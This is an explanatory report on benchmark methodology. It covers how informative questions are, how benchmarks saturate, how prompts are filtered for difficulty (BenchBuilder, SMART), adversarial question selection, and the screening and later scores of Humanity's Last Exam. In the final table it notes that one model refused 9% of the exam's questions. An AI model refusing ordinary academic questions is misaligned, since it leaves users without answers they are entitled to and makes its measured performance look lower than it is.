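This is the pass-times-fail measure for a model of a given ability, multiplied by a². It is highest when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability. The table shows how quickly it falls as the gap between the two grows, for a question with a = 1.5.

| How far the question's difficulty exceeds the model's ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Questions needed to equal one at the model's level |
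|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 unit | 18% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 2 units | 4.7% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 3 units | 1.1% | 0.024 | 23 |

A question that is too easy gives as much information as one that is too hard by the same amount. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. That error is 0.13 units with 100 questions at the model's level and 0.64 units with 100 questions that are three units too hard.

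A benchmark maker therefore can't make up for having few questions just by making them very hard. Wang discusses the argument that a few hard tasks are enough because a model can't solve them by guessing. One success would indeed be convincing if the task were a famous open problem, but a test that hard will almost always end in failure and reveal almost nothing. Once models solve some of the tasks, the usual statistical rules apply again.

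The total information that a question provides across all levels of ability, which is the area under its information curve, equals its discrimination parameter a, regardless of difficulty. Making the question harder moves the curve towards stronger models, so the question provides more information about them and less about weaker ones. A benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty can precisely rank models at that level, but one meant for both small and large models needs a wider range.

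Item response theory has two weaknesses for language models. Its estimates need a lot of data, and most benchmarks have results from far fewer models than a school exam has pupils. Models' answers also vary randomly, so a single answer to each question may reflect luck more than the question itself. Wang cites two studies in which the method did not work well, and suspects that this randomness is partly to blame. NIST uses a related family of statistical models, generalized linear mixed models, to estimate how difficult questions are and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores.

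The second weakness is that the usual version gives each model a single ability. Suppose a benchmark is 80% programming and 20% law, and the best programming models are not the best at law. The estimated ability will then mostly reflect programming, and good law questions will appear to discriminate poorly because models with high "ability" often fail them. Dropping every question with a low a will remove many law questions, so the benchmark will cover less while appearing to measure ability more precisely.

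### Saturation

Benchmarks also become worse at separating models as the models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from the reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

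To measure saturation, they take the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, on each leaderboard. R is the gap between them divided by its standard error, and the index is

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or above.

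These numbers depend heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' assumption that the number of questions, n, should be replaced with its square root when calculating the standard error. They chose this rule to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, and did not derive it from evidence about how similar the questions are. Suppose C and D are the best and fifth-best models on their 500-question benchmark. The rule treats the benchmark as having only 22 questions, which raises the standard error of the gap from 2.05 points to 9.7. The index is then about 0.84, which counts as high saturation, compared with about 0.02 when all 500 questions are counted.

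The evidence on related questions suggests that the square-root rule is much too severe. The largest of Miller's three corrections, the one for DROP, multiplies the standard error by 3.05, which is equivalent to dividing the number of questions by 9.3. DROP's 9,622 questions are therefore equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, but under the square-root rule they would count as only 98. Llewellyn and colleagues found that treating prompts as independent overstated their number by a factor of at most 5.6. Even at that factor, 500 questions would be equivalent to 89 independent ones.

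Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by using the full number of questions. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level, out of five levels, but their order from most to least saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. Recalculating the index from their published figures for five benchmarks shows how much it can change.

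| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n | Gap in standard errors, with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 | 8.7 |

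LiveBench and MATH-500 fail to separate the top five models under either assumption. If their errors were independent, five equally good models would show an average gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth by chance. Under the square-root rule, an 11.4-point gap on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.2 standard errors wide and therefore not significant, which is hard to believe. Using the full n is probably too generous, since leaderboards may combine scores from different test conditions, but it seems closer to the truth.

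The researchers also tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than those with private test questions | No meaningful difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | True in the raw figures, but the multilingual ones were younger (32.9 months against 48.9 on average) |
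| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Unclear, because the synthetic ones were recent; expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Some support for age, none for use once age is taken into account |
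| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

Age complicates most of these comparisons because a type of benchmark that is older on average will tend to look more saturated even if its design has no effect. Taken alone, age had a modest effect that was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. But age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the factors.

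Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a familiar test. The data would also fit the simpler explanation that older benchmarks were written for weaker models, so their questions are easier for current models.

Four benchmarks are too few to show that keeping test sets private doesn't help, and a private set can still help keep questions out of training data. The finding on expert curation is more encouraging for benchmark makers, but the study only observed existing benchmarks. Experts may have chosen harder subjects, in which case difficulty would explain the result better than curation.

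Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. If C and D had the same scores on 5,000 questions instead of 500, the index would fall from 0.84 to 0.58 even with the square-root rule. Adding questions does help a benchmark detect small gaps, but the study can't show that larger benchmarks keep the models' scores further apart.

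The index also doesn't show whether the top models have nearly mastered a benchmark or are all stuck on it. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. If the top five scored between 4% and 6% on another 500-question benchmark, the index would be 0.91. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation, meaning that the scores don't separate the top models but are not near the ceiling. Their example is LiveBench, where the top models cluster at about 79%.

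If a benchmark's questions are sound and cover the task well, saturation means that the best models can do the task, and ranking them requires harder questions. Stagnation has more possible causes. The models may share a weakness that a new training method will overcome, the benchmark may have too few questions to detect real differences, or its marking may reject correct answers. Harder questions would not fix any of these problems, and would make the benchmark even less informative if the models already fail most of the questions.

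## Filtering a large pool for quality and difficulty

Public chatbot traffic is one source of harder questions. Most of the prompts are too easy or too vague to separate strong models, but a large collection also contains thousands of demanding ones, which a language model can find cheaply. In 2024, Li and colleagues built a system called BenchBuilder to do this and used it to create Arena-Hard-Auto. The models they tested are long out of date, but the case still clearly shows the benefits and losses of this kind of filtering.

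### How BenchBuilder selects prompts

BenchBuilder started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It first removed duplicates, non-English prompts, and multi-turn conversations. Duplicates are common on Chatbot Arena. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) reports that capping the site's roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 occurrences each removed about 8.6% of the votes.

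A clustering algorithm then grouped the remaining prompts by meaning into more than 4,000 topics.

Next, a language model checked each prompt against seven criteria and gave it one point for each that it met:

- specificity: the prompt asks for a particular output
- domain knowledge: it draws on one or more specialist fields
- complexity: it has several steps, parts or variables
- problem-solving: the model must actively work something out
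- creativity: the task calls for some inventiveness
- technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct
- real-world application: the task relates to practical use

A topic's score was the average of its prompts' scores. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while one labelled "Design Styles and Influences" scored low. BenchBuilder applied one cut-off to individual prompts and another to topic averages. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, ended up with 250 topics averaging at least 6 out of 7, according to its first account of the work, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). It drew two prompts at random from each topic to make the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto.

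Taking two prompts per topic stops a popular topic from dominating the benchmark. But a subject that the algorithm splits into many topics can get more prompts than one it treats as a single topic.

### The evidence that filtering works

LMSYS compared Arena-Hard-Auto with older benchmarks on twenty models, using Chatbot Arena's English-language ranking as the reference for human preference. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, compared each answer with GPT-4-0314's twice, reversing their order the second time. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the model pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement with the human ranking was 89.1%.

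The filter doesn't account for all of that difference. MT-Bench used only 160 prompts per model, so its confidence intervals would have been wider even with equally good prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a better comparison because it has about 800 prompts and compares answers in pairs. Its prompts come from the test sets of older projects, with no filter like BenchBuilder's, and it separated 83.2% of model pairs. Most of the gain over MT-Bench was therefore possible without searching for hard prompts.

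In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to make a second benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto. They compared it with prompts drawn at random from the same collection.

| Prompts from WildChat | Separability | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by BenchBuilder | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Drawn at random | 75.6% | 36.4% |

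The difference in agreement is much larger than the difference in separability. Since wrongly ordered pairs count against agreement, random prompts that separated about 75.6% of the pairs that the human ranking separates must have put about 56% in the right order and nearly 20% in the wrong one. For the filtered prompts, the share in the wrong order can't have been more than about 6%. So the filter helped here mainly by reducing the number of pairs separated in the wrong order. This may be because both answers to an easy prompt are usually adequate, so the judge chooses on style or length.

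LMSYS also tested the quality scores by sampling 50 prompts at each score and having GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-70b, a weaker open model. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score. A judge from the same family might favour GPT-4, but the pattern also appeared between Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku and between Mistral-large and Mixtral. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so the test supports the overall trend better than it supports any particular cut-off.

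When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, separability fell only to 83.7%, but agreement fell to 66.7% and the three Claude models gained 11 to 17 points. Well-chosen prompts can therefore still separate models under a biased judge, but the ranking may be wrong.

### What the filter discards

A strict cut-off on the same seven criteria removes most ordinary prompts. Li, Chiang and Dunlap had Llama-3-70B score more than a million Chatbot Arena prompts, and only about 20% met six or more of the criteria. Their published examples give an idea of which prompts pass and which fail.

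| Request | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| What cake is | 1 |
| The start of a short story about a man with an iPhone in 1930s America | 3 |
| A home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce, with exact amounts | 6 |
| A step-by-step solution to an integral | 6 |
| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when someone reads them aloud | 7 |

A prompt that scores six can miss only one criterion. A request for a short story nearly always misses both technical accuracy and problem-solving, which disqualifies it however demanding it is. The same is true of most requests for a tactful email or advice about a family quarrel. Programming and mathematics prompts meet both criteria almost automatically. Their scores may even be too high, since the scoring model marked the integral, a standard textbook exercise, as meeting the real-world application criterion.

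The filter therefore gains some of its separation by changing the population of prompts. Suppose that a judge prefers model E to model F on 70% of technical prompts and 52% of everyday ones, and that 30% of the pool is technical. E then wins 57.4% of the time on the whole pool (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 52) and 70% on a benchmark of technical prompts alone. A benchmark maker would need about 350 prompts from the whole pool to show that E is better, but only about 41 technical ones, by the usual sample-size formula. However, the technical benchmark makes E's advantage look much larger than the one most users would notice.

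In a similar case with real models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed about as well as GPT-4-0314 on Chatbot Arena's English leaderboard but scored 20.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where GPT-4-0314 scores 50 by definition. The judge's preferences can't fully explain the gap, because the Llama model also dropped sharply when Li, Chiang and Dunlap ranked models by human votes on hard prompts alone. Both results are informative, but the English leaderboard is more relevant to a company that wants a cheap model for everyday English requests. The 89.1% agreement figure doesn't reflect this disagreement, because the Llama model was not among the twenty models used to calculate it.

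Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects, and LMSYS describes the benchmark as mostly well-defined technical problems. They accepted this skew for two main reasons. Low-scoring topics tended to contain trivial or ambiguous prompts, which do little to show which model is better. LMSYS also argued that developers mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, not to certify how well a model performs, so a benchmark should cheaply predict the results of a fuller evaluation. LMSYS later added a hard-prompts leaderboard partly because users wanted tougher tests.

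These reasons are good for a developer comparing two versions of a model, but weaker for anyone who reads the score as a measure of general helpfulness. The name "Arena-Hard" indicates that the prompts are difficult, but not that the difficulty is mainly technical.

### Arena-Hard since 2025

*Arena-Hard v2.0*, the 2025 revision of the benchmark, has 750 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes them as 500 challenging queries, such as software engineering and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing requests. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts among the 500, so none cover law, medicine or business. On Chatbot Arena, software development and AI made up only about 30% of prompts in 2025.

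The creative-writing prompts restore one kind of request that the original criteria excluded. The judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which *JudgeArena* (2026) lists as Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts. Separating the two is sensible because a reader who cares about only one can look at that score. But advice, summaries and everyday explanations still have no category of their own.

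A related benchmark, m-Arena-Hard, extends Arena-Hard beyond English. Its version of Arena-Hard v2.0 has the same 498 prompts in each of 23 languages. This tests whether a model can handle those problems in Hindi, for example, but not whether it can handle the problems Hindi speakers bring to a chatbot.

Harder prompts also don't guarantee a stable ranking. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the 500 hard prompts with o3-mini's three times, using the same answers and instructions each time. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on an average of 21.2% of the prompts from one run to another. Several models had similar scores, so the small change in score was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th and back to 11th out of 28. Yorke chose two closely matched models, so the share of changed verdicts would probably be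 lower for an uneven pair.

Outcomes changed most often on close calls. When a separate run had rated the two answers as equal, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% at the two widest margins. A benchmark maker who keeps prompts because a judge preferred one model's answer in a single run will therefore keep some by luck. Repeating the judgement before selecting would remove many of those prompts.

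In November 2025, the voting site LMArena launched Arena Expert, a leaderboard based on live human votes that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, but 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. On the usual Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected results, Opus would be expected to win slightly fewer than half of their contests on general prompts and about 65% on expert prompts.

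LMArena concludes that expert prompts differentiate the best models better. They clearly do for this pair, but the two leaderboards also measure different things. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9. If experts ask more questions that benefit from long reasoning, a typical user may see little of the difference.

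### SMART filtering

BenchBuilder searches a pool of raw prompts, but developers can also filter a finished benchmark that has become too easy. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) does this for three multiple-choice tests: ARC, which covers school science; MMLU; and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The method first deletes exact duplicates and any section that differs greatly in form from the rest, then applies three filters.

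1. **Easy questions.** Seven leading open models answer every question. If all seven are right and each gives the correct option a probability above 0.8, the question counts as easy. The method deletes 90% of these questions and keeps a random 10%, so that the test can still catch a future model that gets them wrong.
2. **Contaminated questions.** The models see only the answer options, without the question. If all seven still choose correctly with the same confidence, the method assumes that the question was in their training data and deletes it. Some of these questions may simply have options that give the answer away, but those are poor test questions too.
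3. **Near-duplicates.** A program measures how close the questions are in meaning, groups those that fall below a distance threshold, and deletes half of each group at random.

The easy filter removed the most. It classed 64.4% of ARC and 35.0% of MMLU as easy, while the contamination filter caught at most 4.4% of any dataset. The table shows the overall effect, and its last three columns give the correlation between 29 models' accuracy and their Chatbot Arena scores.

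| Dataset | Questions before | Questions after | Original | SMART | Random cut to the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

The shorter tests save a lot of computing time and hardly change the order of the models (rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98). The evidence that they match human preferences better is weak. Agreement improved noticeably on ARC but only slightly on MMLU, and it got slightly worse on CommonsenseQA.

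Filtering also moved the scores further apart without making the comparison much more reliable. On MMLU, the gap between the top two models grew from 1.8 points to 2.9, but the standard error also grew because there were fewer questions. The gap was about four standard errors both before and after filtering.

Deleting questions that both models pass widens the gap between their scores but adds no information. The invented models C and D scored 90% and 86% on 500 questions, and both were right on the same 410. If 300 of those 410 are deleted, C scores 75% and D scores 65%. The gap grows from 4 points to 10, but its paired standard error grows from 1.5 points to 3.8, so the gap is still about 2.6 standard errors. BenchBuilder can do better because it replaces the deleted questions with more informative prompts from a large pool.

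SMART filtering changed MMLU's subject mix, even though its rules don't favor technical subjects. It removed 73% of the questions on high-school government and politics, 67% of those on high-school psychology and 63% of those on marketing, but only 3% of those on college mathematics. The five mathematics and statistics subjects grew from 7.6% of the benchmark to 11.9%. Professional law, which was also hard for the models, grew from 10.9% to 16.8%. A model that is good at law would therefore gain in the overall score relative to one that is good at psychology. Weighting the subjects back to their original shares could have prevented this.

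The makers also deleted all 895 of MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions because their form was unusual and they doubted that such questions belonged in a general benchmark. That decision may be reasonable, but it is an editorial judgement about what to measure, and it removed more questions than the contamination filter did.

The choice of models also affects what counts as easy. The method removed 43.0% of MMLU with all seven models and an average of 49.6% with random groups of four, because four models agree more often than seven. Filtering with stronger models would probably remove even more, so a benchmark filtered this way needs filtering again as models improve.

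## Keeping only the questions that models fail

SMART filtering keeps a tenth of a benchmark's easy questions. Adversarial selection is stricter and keeps a question only if one or more chosen models, called the screening models, fail it. This makes a benchmark much harder, which can delay saturation. It also gives the screening models low scores almost by definition, so low scores on such a benchmark should be interpreted with care.

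Benchmark makers have used adversarial selection to filter finished datasets, guide paid writers who try to fool a live model, and screen questions that experts submit.

### Filtering a finished dataset with AFLite

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) is an algorithm that removes questions a model can answer by a shortcut. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then tested it on several well-known datasets.

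One of these was SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing gives about 33% accuracy. But RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached 72% when given only the second sentence of each pair, so the wording of that sentence must have been enough to predict many of the answers.

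AFLite works as follows, with the settings that Le Bras and colleagues used for SNLI:

1. Train a strong model on a random 10% of the data, then set that 10% aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Pick 50,000 of these examples at random, train a simple classifier to predict their answers from the numbers, and have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
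3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the runs that did not use it for training.
4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, provided that each scores at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

Suppose that 58 of the 64 classifiers did not train on a particular example, and 52 of those 58 predict its answer correctly. The example's score is 0.90, so AFLite will probably delete it early. Repeating the process makes the remaining set harder. When the researchers instead used one model to cut SNLI to the same size in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

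| Accuracy on SNLI | Full dataset | Random cut to the same size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people on the full dataset and 15.2 points below them after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original score overstated what the model could do. Some independent evidence comes from HANS, a test designed so that shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. RoBERTa did better on all three parts of HANS when trained on the filtered data rather than the full dataset, and its accuracy on one part rose from 28.2% to 46.3%.

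However, the procedure explains part of the reversal. AFLite deleted the examples that were easy for classifiers built on RoBERTa, with no similar filter for examples that were easy for people. When a weaker model supplied the numbers in step 1, RoBERTa's score fell by 13.7 points instead of 30.0. The smaller drop is better evidence of shortcuts that many models share, since RoBERTa wasn't used to choose those examples.

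The ten-point drop in human performance suggests that AFLite also removes questions that are just easy. In one deleted pair, the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second is "A man smiles." Readers can tell that the second follows from the first just by understanding them. AFLite measures only how predictable an answer is, so it can't distinguish a question whose wording gives away the answer from a fair but easy one.

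Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training and test examples together. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted AFLite to filter only a test set. Its classifiers learn from the training examples alone, and each round removes every test example that reaches the threshold. With most screening models, the first round removed more than half of the test set. The choice of screening model can also distort the ranking of the other models.

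### Writing questions against a live model

Writers who see a model's answer at once can search for new ways to make it fail, while a filter can only choose among existing questions. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to do this for the same task as SNLI. A worker saw a short passage and a target answer, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a sentence to match. The worker kept trying until the model's prediction was wrong, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

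In one example, the passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model wrongly judged that this followed from the passage.

An apparent model failure may be the question writer's mistake, so two other people checked each one, and a third settled any disagreement. They confirmed only about half of the failures, which reduced the failure rate from 18.5% of all examples to 9.5%. Without this check, nearly half of the questions in the test would have been disputed.

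After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and began again. They built each round's test set entirely from confirmed failures.

| Round | Screening model | Confirmed failures as a share of all examples | Average number of tries | Screening model's score on the round's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0% |
| 2 | Group of RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% |
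| 3 | Stronger group of RoBERTa models | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% |

BERT scored zero in the first round because the test set contained only examples it had failed, and it gives the same answer each time it sees the same example. In the later rounds, the system picked a model at random from a group for each try. A sentence that fooled one model did not always fool the others, so the scores rose above zero but stayed well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues take these low scores as evidence that the workers had found weaknesses common to that type of model.

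*Beat the AI* (2020) collected reading comprehension questions, accepting only those that the model failed. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a web platform for running such projects continuously. Confirmed failures made up between 33% and 44% of the examples in its first four tasks, and the researchers concluded that language processing was far from solved. But the people writing these examples were trying to fool the models, so an ordinary user would probably see far fewer failures.

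Kiela and colleagues defend the focus on deliberate attacks by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average case if a model is to work in a critical system. They concede that the method can produce unnatural text and that the examples may depend too heavily on the particular model under attack. To address these problems, they propose using several different models at once and mixing the results with naturally collected data. For a test of whether models can recognize positive and negative opinions, they asked workers to edit sentences from real reviews. The edited sentences were more varied than those that workers invented from scratch.

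Cost is another drawback. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI, and the cost tends to rise as models improve. Kiela and colleagues report that in *Beat the AI*, each valid question took longer to produce when the screening model was stronger. People also answered the resulting questions less accurately.

### Screening expert questions for Humanity's Last Exam

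By 2024, crowd workers would have struggled to find enough questions that the leading models failed. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, a data company, turned to academics to build *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They attracted contributors with a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be named as a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

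Each question needed a short answer that a program could mark, which ruled out open-ended questions. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription.

Contributors had to test each question on leading models before they could submit it. They tested questions with images on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those four models plus o1-mini and o1-preview. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives the numbers at each stage.

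| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to stump the models | more than 70,000 | |
| Questions that stumped the models | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public questions | 2,500 | 42% |

The makers also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. After release, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This was a second round of adversarial selection, aimed at models with search tools.

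Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, followed by biology and medicine at 11% and computer science and AI at 10%, while engineering makes up 4%. A model that improves by ten points in mathematics alone gains 4.1 points overall, but the same improvement in engineering adds only 0.4. The makers say they emphasized mathematics to test reasoning skills that apply across many fields. The format probably contributed too, since hard mathematics problems often have short answers that are easy to mark.

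The passing rule depended on the type of question. A question that required a model to write its own answer passed only if every screening model got it wrong. Multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options, could pass even if one model got them right, because a model will sometimes pick the right option by luck.

If six models guess at random among five options, there is a 74% chance that at least one is right. Requiring every model to fail a question would therefore reject about three-quarters of the questions on which all six were guessing. Allowing one model to answer correctly lowers that share to about a third.

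The main text of the paper states the rule differently, requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. For a text-only question with five options, the two versions give the same result, because one correct answer from six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and two correct answers would be 33%. For an image question with five options, the results differ, because one correct answer from four models is 25%, which is above 20%.

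### Why screened models later score above zero

The screening models should have failed nearly every question in the exam, but when the makers tested them again, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The main reason is that a model may answer the same question differently each time, so it can fail a question during screening and get it right later.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. A model solves 800 of them 90% of the time and the other 200 only 10% of the time, so its expected score on the whole pool is 74%. The benchmark's maker runs the model once and keeps only the questions the model fails. On average, that leaves 80 of the easier questions (10% of 800) and 180 of the harder ones (90% of 200).

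The same model then takes the new 260-question test. On average, it would solve 72 of the 80 easier questions and 18 of the 180 harder ones. That is 90 in total, or about 35%, although it failed every one of these questions the first time.

Requiring repeated failures removes most questions that a model failed only by chance. A model has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of failing an easier question three times in a row, so on average fewer than one of the 800 easier questions will remain.

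| Failures required | Questions kept | Share of kept questions that are easier | Score on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 74% |
| One | 260 | 31% | 35% |
| Two | 170 | 5% | 14% |
| Three | 147 | 0.5% | 10% |

The score levels off at 10% because the model still solves the harder questions 10% of the time. A drawback of repeated screening is that requiring three failures discards 54 of the 200 harder questions.

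Allowing retries has the opposite effect. Suppose a contributor can try up to five versions of a question, including the original, and rewording doesn't change its difficulty. The model then has a 41% chance of failing an easier question at least once. The test would keep about 328 easier questions and nearly all of the 200 harder ones, and the model would score about 60% on retest. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could revise their questions, and the makers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. However, for most questions, several models had to fail the same version, which offers some protection because the same questions are often hard for different models.

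Guessing also keeps scores above zero. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question and failed all the others would score up to 4.8% (24% of the exam, with at most a one-in-five chance of guessing each question correctly). Three of the four screening models above scored less than this, more likely because the screening favoured questions with a tempting wrong option than because the models are worse than random at academic questions in general.

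The makers decided against retesting the models to remove every question that any of them now answered correctly. They kept these questions as "a natural component" of the dataset. This seems the right choice, because further filtering would have brought the scores closer to zero without revealing anything new about the models, and would have tied the exam more closely to the weaknesses of those particular models. The makers also warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

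A new model's score should therefore be compared with the screening models' scores on retest, not with zero. In the invented example, a new model no better than the screening model could score 35%, even though the screening model had failed every question during screening. Someone who didn't know about the retest could easily mistake this for a major improvement.

### What the low launch scores meant

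The low scores at launch were partly a result of selection, as the makers acknowledge. In the invented example, the same model scores 74% on the pool, 35% after one round of screening and 10% after three. In the real exam, about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts (81%) did not get past the screening models. Some of these attempts may have been different versions of the same question. Even so, the models often succeeded on questions that experts had written to defeat them, and those successes do not count towards the published scores.

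The makers removed most of the questions that o1 or another screening model could answer, and o1 scored 8.0% on those that remained. Its score therefore does not mean that it could answer only 8% of expert-level academic questions.

Selection does not fully explain the low scores, though. Phan and colleagues also tested models that had not taken part in the screening. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, while on the text-only questions DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. These models should have done much better if the questions had only exploited quirks of the screening models, so the exam was hard for that whole generation of models.

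"Humanity's Last Exam" describes the low scores as a marked gap between models and human experts. The comparison is uneven, because the screening removed questions that models could answer but not questions that most experts would fail. Contributors wrote questions and answers in their own specialties, so a mathematician would probably do badly on the question about hummingbird anatomy. The exam compares each model with the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 specialists, a much higher standard than one expert could meet.

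### The exam's scores since 2025

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The highest score in the *Nature* version, published in January 2026, was GPT-5's 25.3%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rise from 8% to 74.2% is too large for differences in testing to explain, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The early tests used a standard prompt and had o3-mini judge the answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public leaderboard run by one of the exam's makers, uses the same judge and sets the temperature to zero where possible. Other testers have used different judges or given the models tools.

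| Model | Score | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | The exam's makers | Standard prompt; o1 was a screening model |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | The exam's makers | Standard prompt; text-only questions |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | The exam's makers | Standard prompt |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Artificial Analysis | The model refused 9% of the questions |
| Leaderboard's top model, November 2026 | 54.8% | Scale Labs | Standard prompt; temperature zero where possible |
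| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | Anthropic | No tools; Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Anthropic | Web search and code; Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Anthropic | With tools |

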